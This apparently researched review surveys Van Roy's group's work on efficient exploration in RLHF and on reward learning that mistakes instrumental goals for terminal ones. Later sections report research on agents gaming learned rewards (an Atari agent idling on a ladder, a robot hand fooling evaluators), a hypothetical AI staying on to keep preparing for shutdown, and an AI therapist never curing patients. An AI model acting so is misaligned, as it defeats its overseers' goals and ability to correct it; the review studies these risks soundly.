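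On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a standard classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, although it was less than twice the size of a single classifier. Adding the epinet hardly changed the classifier's predictions for single images. Osband and colleagues proved that the training method approaches exact Bayesian inference, but their proof covers only linear models with Gaussian noise.

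*The Neural Testbed* shows how much the prior networks matter. On small synthetic problems, the average error in predicting ten labels jointly was 1.37 for a single network, 1.36 for an ordinary ensemble and 1.02 for an ensemble with prior networks. All three had an error of about 0.13 when predicting single labels. Van Roy's team used ensembles of small networks, not epinets, in both of its main experiments with language models. It added prior networks in the later one.

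### The 2024 experiments

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) first applied these tools to RLHF. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses, and the agent picked two to compare. A simulator then chose between them. It was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preference data from Anthropic, and it agreed with about 75% of the human choices in held-out data.

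The agent updated its own reward model after every 32 choices, while the language model never changed. To test what the agent had learned, the researchers had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each new prompt and took the one the agent's reward model scored highest. They measured how often the simulator preferred that response to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

They compared four ways of picking the pair:

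- Passive exploration takes two responses at random, as standard RLHF does.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high scores and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair for which the predicted choice varies most with the epistemic index.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two values of the index and takes the top-scoring response under each.

Double Thompson sampling performed best, needing only about a tenth as many queries to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. For one prompt, the reward models under both double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration at some point gave the higher score to the response that the simulator scored lower. Only the double Thompson sampling agent, which remained uncertain and kept learning, corrected the mistake.

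Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used queries to gather information that did not help find good responses, such as the exact score of a response that was already clearly poor. Information-directed sampling (IDS) avoids this.

All four curves levelled off. The researchers attributed this to the limited capacity of the reward models, which were small networks on top of a frozen Gemini Nano. They still hoped that much more feedback could eventually produce ideas beyond human ability, because people can recognise a brilliant idea they could not have come up with.

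### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained the language model as well. They started with a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, and used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. The simulator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They measured performance by win rate, the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the simulator would prefer the trained model's response to the original model's.

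The agent's reward model starts as a copy of Gemma with a main "head" that outputs a score. Each of 100 ensemble members adds to this score the outputs of two small networks, a fixed prior network and a trainable one. Together they increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. A training round has five steps:

1. The language model writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every ensemble member predicts the probability that a person would choose one response over the other. The algorithm selects the pair with the greatest variance in these predictions.
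3. The simulator makes one choice per prompt, or 64 in all.
4. The algorithm adjusts the main part of the reward model to make those choices more probable. It then trains each ensemble member's trainable network separately.
5. The algorithm updates the language model using the main score. For each prompt it uses the pair that it sent for feedback, and also the highest-scoring response paired with the lowest. It then does a similar update on 64 new prompts, for which it relies on the reward model's scores alone.

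If half of the ensemble members give a response a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50% and the variance is 0.16. If all of them give it 50%, as they should for two paraphrases, the average is the same but the variance is zero. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

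To update the language model $\pi_\theta$, the algorithm changes the probability of a response $Y$ in proportion to how likely it is to beat the other response $Y'$:

$$\left(p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(Y \mid X).$$

Another term keeps the model close to a running average of its own recent parameters. Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number $\epsilon$ an "affirmative nudge". The algorithm uses every pair in both orders, so without the nudge the two signals cancel. For example, if $Y$ has an 80% chance of winning, $Y$ gets $+0.3$ and $Y'$ gets $-0.3$. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, they get $+0.35$ and $-0.25$.

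Without the nudge, the win rate in online training rose for a while and then "tanked". A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and the researchers could also go back to a version of the model saved before it, but both remedies gave worse results than the nudge. A plausible explanation is that lowering the probability of bad responses does not determine which responses replace them, so it is safer to reinforce good responses slightly more than to suppress bad ones.

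Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent for feedback | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The original | Random | Once, after all the choices |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest retrained version | Random | From scratch, every 25,600 choices |
| Online RLHF | The current version | Random | After every 64 choices |
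| Information-directed exploration | The current version | Greatest variance | After every 64 choices |

Information-directed exploration did best. It matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. Exploration explains only part of this tenfold gain, because periodic and online RLHF also did much better than offline RLHF. The fairest test of exploration is the comparison with online RLHF, which also updates after every batch and includes the nudge. The two algorithms' reward models had different kinds of main head, but the researchers found that switching the head did not improve the other algorithms.

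The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain: one million choices with the new algorithm would do as much as a billion with offline RLHF. To get this figure, the researchers fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate $w$ after $n$ choices,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

The constant $a$ is the number of choices at which the model matches the original, and $b$ determines how fast its loss rate falls after that, with every tenfold increase in $n$ dividing the rate by $10^b$. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, $b$ must be roughly twice as large for the new algorithm as for offline RLHF. Asghari and colleagues do not give the fitted values.

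The tenfold gain was measured, but the 1,000-fold gain should be treated as a guess. It is a projection to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as the experiment's prompts could supply, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. On that curve, the win rate approaches 100% without levelling off sooner, which seems unlikely for prompts like the one about drinking water. If the original model already gives the right one-word answer, training can't produce a much better one.

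### Limits of the simulation

No people took part in the experiment, and the simulator that supplied the training choices also scored the results. If the simulator has a quirk that people do not share, an efficient algorithm will learn to exploit it sooner, and the win rate will rise as if the model had improved.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen. Small language models trained on a weak judge's choices often had win rates above 90% against their original versions, according to that judge, but their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than ten percentage points. Stronger judges caused less damage. Gemini 1.5 Pro is far larger than the Gemma model it judged, which probably helps, but a second judge or a set of human ratings would have been a better safeguard.

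The simulator also generates choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the agent's reward model assumes too, so it cannot show the IIA violations that Van Roy's group described in 2023. Those violations matter less for pairs, but the agent still has the advantage of an exactly correct assumption about how choices depend on scores, which it would not have with real people. A reviewer in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, in the issue *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, found the gain within the simulator convincing but was less sure that it would carry over to real annotators, other mixes of prompts or stronger models.

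Van Roy writes on his Stanford University homepage that Google uses the team's technology in its products, which suggests that some of it works outside simulations. However, he does not name the products there or say whether they use this algorithm, and he gives no results.

The name "information-directed" also overstates what the algorithm does. IDS weighs regret against information, whereas the 2026 algorithm leaves out regret and maximises the variance of the predicted choice. For choices between two responses, this variance is roughly proportional to the information that the choice would give about the epistemic index, as long as the average predictions are similar. Leaving out regret is reasonable when every label costs the same and no user receives a bad response. But the variance also reflects information that does not help identify the best response.

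This is essentially the infomax rule, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. It may work better in the newer system because the language model improves during training. In 2024 the candidates always came from the same unimproved model, so infomax could keep selecting poor responses for feedback. In the 2026 system, such responses should become rarer among the sixteen candidates. The paper's main comparison does not include double Thompson sampling, so it does not show which rule is now better.

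### Results from other groups

No one appears to have independently replicated the results of Asghari and colleagues so far. Replication would be difficult because they deliberately left out details that others would need, and their prompts came from an internal collection. Other groups have tested similar ideas, with mixed results.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They used an epistemic neural network to select pairs from the responses of 30 open-weight models, had a language model judge the pairs, and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the results with DPO. Random pairs raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for double Thompson sampling and 1.6 for infomax.

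Their own methods did much better by looking for pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. One of them, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws two hypotheses and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other. It raised the average score by 12.7 points. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the new methods beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

These results are more consistent with those of Asghari and colleagues than they seem. DPO trains the language model on the same pairs the judge compares, and the model learns little from a pair of strong responses. The 2026 algorithm uses the judged pairs mainly to improve the reward model, then trains the language model partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which also differ a lot in quality.

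But when Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models instead, infomax still had no clear advantage over random pairs. Infomax improved scores on a reward model benchmark by 29.7 points and random pairs by 27.8, and the researchers do not consider differences under two points significant. Uncertainty about a pair evidently does not make it useful for every kind of training.

Oh and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. In online DPO with models of up to seven billion parameters, active selection did not consistently beat random selection, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. Their method did seem to prevent some collapses in the weakest model. However, it selected prompts for which the language model's responses had high entropy, and so were hard to predict. Entropy is also high when there are many good ways to answer, so it mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.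 The study is therefore good evidence against using entropy as a substitute for epistemic uncertainty, but it provides little evidence about epistemic neural networks.

Another approach adds a bonus to the reward for responses that the model has rarely tried. Li, Oh and Li (2025) proved in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that a common form of this bonus makes no difference under the usual penalty for departing from the original model, and that under related penalties it pulls the model back toward familiar responses. They proposed a corrected bonus. They also argued that methods that estimate uncertainty, including epistemic neural networks, require too much computation for large language models. The 2026 system added few parameters, which suggests that this view is too pessimistic, at least for ensembles that share one large network.

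Bonuses can also lead an algorithm to compare the wrong responses. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with one good response and two equally bad ones. The bonus favours the bad responses because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one. The algorithm then keeps comparing the two bad responses with each other, which provides no information about the good one. Li and Yan proved that this can continue for an exponentially long time with a probability of at least 16%. Their solution is to compare a response from the current model with one from the previous version.

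The variance rule largely avoids this mistake because it measures uncertainty about the comparison itself. But it can only choose among the sixteen responses the model writes, so it cannot help if none of them is good.

Asghari and colleagues' algorithm requests feedback on a pair of responses for every prompt, and they list choosing prompts as a next step. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) took up a version of this in *AERO*. Each reward model in their ensemble votes for the best of 20 responses. If the votes are widely spread, the algorithm requests a real label. Otherwise, it trains the language model on the ensemble's prediction, but never trains the ensemble on it, because that would reinforce the ensemble's errors.

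With the same number of real labels, this method beat three other online methods on two models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. Its advantage was smaller over one of the three, SEA, which already used an ensemble to choose pairs. However, the "real" labels came from another reward model, which also determined the win rates.

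## How reward learning mistakes means for ends, 2024 to 2026

Even well-chosen comparisons are of limited use if the reward model learns the wrong goals from them. Common methods of reward learning confuse terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they want as means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) illustrate the difference in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

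### Choices that look ahead

When a task takes many steps, developers can show people two short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. The standard model, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that people choose by partial return, the total reward within each clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people also look ahead. Someone who compares two clips of a chess game will care who is likely to win from the position at the end of each clip, even if neither clip shows a win.

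They propose that people choose by bootstrapped return instead:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The sum is the partial return. $V(s_T)$ is the value the person assigns to the clip's last state, and it may be wrong. The difference between two clips' bootstrapped returns goes into the usual logit formula.

Suppose a robot is in the second cell of a row of seven, with a treasure worth 10 in the last cell, and each step costs 1. One clip shows the robot taking one step left, and another shows it taking two steps right. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so the standard model predicts that people will tend to favour the step left. Someone who looks ahead sees that this step leaves the robot six steps from the treasure, for a bootstrapped return of $-1 + 4 = 3$, while the other clip leaves it three steps away, for $-2 + 7 = 5$, and so favours the steps right. But someone who wrongly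 believes that the row wraps around will think that the left end is one step from the treasure. That person scores the step left at $-1 + 9 = 8$ and favours it, even though both people want the same thing.

In 2022, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues had proposed an alternative that also allows for foresight. It scores a clip by its cumulative advantage. An action's advantage is how far it falls short of the best available action, so the best action has an advantage of zero. But to recover rewards from advantages, the learner has to assume that the person understands the environment. If it knows that the row does not wrap around and sees someone prefer the step to the left, it will infer a large reward at the left end. A learner that uses bootstrapped return fits $r$ and $V$ together, and the person's mistake ends up in $V$.

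The data can separate the reward function from the value function because rewards count at every step of a clip, while the value counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same state, their final values cancel, so any preference between them must come from the rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy make this precise in their Alignment Theorem, which rests on two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over complete, endless futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They must imagine all these futures in the same way, and the starting point must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. By the theorem, some pair $(r, V)$ then reproduces the person's preferences between clips, and in any such pair, $r$ also expresses their preferences over complete futures.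 Mistaken beliefs change $V$ and shift all the rewards by the same constant, but this shift does not affect which future is better.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side of the grid, and so valued all the corners highly. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 choices, or 600 per cell, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although they had made the task harder by removing clips that ended in the same state. Learning was slower when the values were larger, and faster when all clips ended in the same state. The simulated people followed the bootstrapped return model exactly, so the experiment does not test whether real people do.

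Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether it recovers the person's goals from unlimited data:

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
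| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming bootstrapped return is never worse than assuming partial return, because partial return is the special case in which $V$ is zero everywhere. As far as Van Roy's published work shows, bootstrapped return has not yet been applied to large language models. Asghari and colleagues list it as a possible next step for training on multi-turn conversations and for AI agents.

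### A small error with the worst possible result

The 2025 paper asks how much harm the standard assumption can do. Marklund and colleagues presented it at AAAI, a major AI conference, in January 2026. They say that a learned reward $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some $k$ and some $\beta$ between 0 and 1 (but not 0). $V_*$ is the value function under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. The constants $c$ and $k$ are there because rescaling or shifting a reward function does not change which policy is best.

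Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental state has a reward of −1, and the terminal state has a large reward $M$. In the common state, the agent can stay or try to move to the instrumental state, which succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. In the instrumental state, it can stay or move to the terminal state, and this move always succeeds. From the terminal state, it returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

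Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the others. It earns $20 - 1 = 19$ every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental state 0.2 instead of −1. Going around the cycle yields $20.2/102 \approx 0.198$ of learned reward per step, while staying in the instrumental state yields 0.2, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average, and it would have done better by never leaving the common state.

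Very little conflation is enough to trap the agent. Relative to the common state, the instrumental state has a reward of −1 but a value of 18.6, since the treasure is only one step away. A mixture with a little over 6% value is sufficient. In general, the critical degree of conflation is roughly $1/M + \epsilon$, so it shrinks as the goal becomes more valuable and harder to get back to.

Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems. The first is that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to an average reward of −1 in this example if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. For 10% conflation, their proof requires an $M$ above 900, but the calculation above shows that much smaller values can suffice.

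The second theorem shows how conflation can arise. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, the learner assumes partial return, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state. The starting state's reward cancels, so people's choices depend only on the values of the next states. Partial return doesn't include those values, so the learner treats them as reward. With unlimited data, the conflation is complete, and the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

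The third theorem combines these results to show that a reward function learned this way produces the worst outcome in the three-state example. With $\epsilon = 1/100$, this happens for any $M$ above about 1.01, which covers nearly every case in which the goal is worth pursuing. Marklund and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that longer clips would produce a mixture of reward and value, with the same bad result.

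### Where this could happen

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. Some states have high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others have high value and are easy to revisit but have a reward well below average. One of their hypothetical examples is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A cured patient leaves, so an AI that gets reward for each short success might keep setting one-minute exercises and never cure anyone.

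They also apply the idea to shutdown. Suppose a person wants an AI system to shut down and therefore values steps toward shutdown. If the learned reward includes some of that value, the system may stay on to keep taking those steps. This differs from the familiar worry that a system will resist shutdown because it can't achieve its other goals once it is off. The shutdown example would satisfy both conditions, because a system can shut down only once but may be able to prepare for it repeatedly. They argue that this could happen but offer no experiment.

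Their main empirical evidence is from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from comparisons of clips less than two seconds long. They then froze some of the reward models and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three of the nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the learned reward rose while the real score collapsed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

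This shows that the trap can occur outside a three-state example, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The frozen reward models seem to have learned from simulated choices, because Ibarz and colleagues took the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human choices. The simulated judge used only the game's score within each clip and did not look ahead. The reward model probably assigned reward to the top rung because a comparison between clips doesn't show which moment earned the points. Instrumental states can therefore be assigned reward even if people do not look ahead.

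Ibarz and colleagues also found that the problem persisted only when they froze the reward model. When people or the simulator kept comparing new clips during training, they marked down the exploits as they appeared. The online method that Van Roy's team described in 2026 also keeps updating its reward model. But Marklund and colleagues argue, in effect, that fixing one such fault may only lead the agent to pursue the next instrumental goal. Ongoing feedback also works only if people notice the fault, which is easy with an agent stuck on a ladder but would be harder with a therapist whose patients report small successes every week.

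### How general is the result?

The severe-misalignment theorems cover one environment with three states. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work and say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

The result also depends on what people's choices express. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied the same mistake when people choose by cumulative advantage. The standard method then learns the advantage function and uses it as a reward. They proved that this does no harm if the function is exact. The best action always has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative advantage, so the agent maximizes its total by taking the best action each time. In the three-state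 example, staying in the instrumental state has an advantage of about −1.19, so the agent would move on.

In practice the learned function is only approximate, and the choices do not fix its zero point. If some loop of actions has a positive total, the agent can repeat it forever and never finish its task. If all loops have negative totals, the agent will try to finish even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid environments, and this rule correctly predicted 73 of the 75 cases in which using the advantage as a reward changed performance. They warn against concluding that the standard model is safe.

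For equally long clips that start in the same state, bootstrapped return and cumulative advantage predict the same choices if each move has only one possible outcome and people's beliefs are correct. In that case, the harm depends on what the reward model can represent. An advantage scores an action in a state, but the reward models in Marklund and colleagues' second theorem and in the Atari experiments score only states, so they cannot directly represent advantages.

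This failure also depends on whether the agent adds up its learned reward over time. Relative to the common state, the values in the three-state example are 0, 18.6 and 19.8. An agent that always headed for the next state with the higher value would behave perfectly, but one that adds up the values gets stuck. Knox and colleagues pointed out that developers of systems such as ChatGPT trained them to choose each response separately, without planning for later turns. Such training is less prone to this failure than training agents to maximise reward over long tasks.

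### What evaluators believe

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) considers another mistake evaluators can make, which is to misjudge the agent's abilities. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An evaluator who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and an imperfect agent that learns from this choice may drive off the edge. In a study with human participants, simple prompts about what the agent could do changed people's preferences significantly. In simulations, the best policies usually came from evaluators with realistic expectations, and assuming a perfect agent often led to worse ones.

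Dandekar and colleagues suggest correcting evaluators' beliefs, while Marklund and Van Roy want a learner that works whatever people believe. In principle, bootstrapped return can handle the cliff road, because the future a person imagines includes how the agent will drive. Misplaced confidence would become part of $V$, which the learner can discard. But Marklund and Van Roy have no comparable data from real people.

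Their method also assumes that people can see what happened in a clip. Lang and Forré (2025) drop this assumption in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators watching on video approved because they thought it was holding the ball. A learner that accounted for this belief could attribute the approval to grasping instead of hovering. Lang and Forré show that some ambiguity about people's values can remain even then, but that it disappears if people's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Their work is theoretical, and the hard part is specifying what a real evaluator believes, which they suggest approximating with large AI models.

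### Paying to ask

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) applies Van Roy's theory of exploration more directly to alignment. In earlier work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot does not know what a person wants, but both know how the environment works. In the paper's bandit alignment problems, the agent has to learn both what the person wants and how the environment works, and it incurs a penalty for each question it asks.

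In their main example, action $a$ produces outcome 1 with probability $\phi_a$ and outcome 0 otherwise. The person likes outcome 1 to degree $\theta_a$ and outcome 0 to degree $1-\theta_a$, so the expected reward is

$$\phi_a\theta_a + (1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a).$$

The agent starts out knowing neither number and never sees its reward. It can ask the person about any action, with a penalty of 1 per question, and the answer is "yes" with probability $\theta_a$ and "no" otherwise. If it never asks, its best estimate of every $\theta_a$ stays at 0.5, and every action has an expected reward of 0.5 however well the agent understands the environment.

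Thompson sampling fails completely here. It never asks anything, because a question always costs 1 and so can't be the best action. (Jeon and Van Roy say that it picks among the other actions uniformly at random. In fact it comes to favour those with predictable outcomes, but this does not improve its expected reward.)

An agent that explores for a fixed period and then stops does badly too, because it may permanently settle on the wrong action. Jeon and Van Roy compare this to developers who collect feedback before they release a model and then stop learning. In simulations with 16 actions, agents that explored for 3,200 or 16,000 rounds, and used half of those rounds to ask questions, still often missed the best action. Repeating the questions at regular intervals doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent never stops giving up rounds to ask them.

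IDS does ask questions, because it weighs the regret from asking against the information gained. Jeon and Van Roy prove that its regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\,|\mathcal{A}|^{3/4}T^{3/4}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ counts both actions and questions, so its average regret per round goes to zero. The bound is very loose. With 16 actions and 16 questions, it takes trillions of rounds to guarantee better performance than picking actions at random. In the simulations, IDS did far better than the bound, with regret that grew roughly as $\sqrt{T}$.

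The example shows that an agent can have a reason to ask people what they want without a separate rule requiring it to. But it leaves out the difficulty that Marklund and Van Roy study, because the answers are direct evidence of what the person likes and don't depend on the person's predictions about the future, which could be wrong.

### Van Roy's public position on safety

The clearest statement about safety in Van Roy's recent work is in the 2026 exploration paper, where Asghari and colleagues write that efficient exploration should be "a cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence". An obvious objection is that learning more from less data also makes AI systems more capable sooner. Asghari and colleagues acknowledge this just before the quoted sentence, writing that more informative data can speed up the learning of both new capabilities and the human preferences that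 should guide their use.

That reply is correct, but it does not show that safety gains more than capabilities do. The two are also hard to separate in the paper's results. In one example, the model trained by ordinary offline RLHF gets a multiple-choice problem about walking speeds wrong, and the model trained with efficient exploration gets it right. People prefer correct answers, so learning their preferences faster also made the model better at solving problems. The argument for safety is stronger if what people want is harder to learn than how to do it, but the paper does not try to show that.

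Van Roy is also on the senior editorial board of the Alignment Journal, which lists "mathematical models of misalignment risk" among his interests. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is on the board too. The journal aims to clarify and address the challenges of designing a superintelligent AI aligned with human values. It seeks claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, and it welcomes negative results such as impossibility theorems and counterexamples. The three-state example fits that description well, though the exploration paper fits it less well, since it mainly reports performance.
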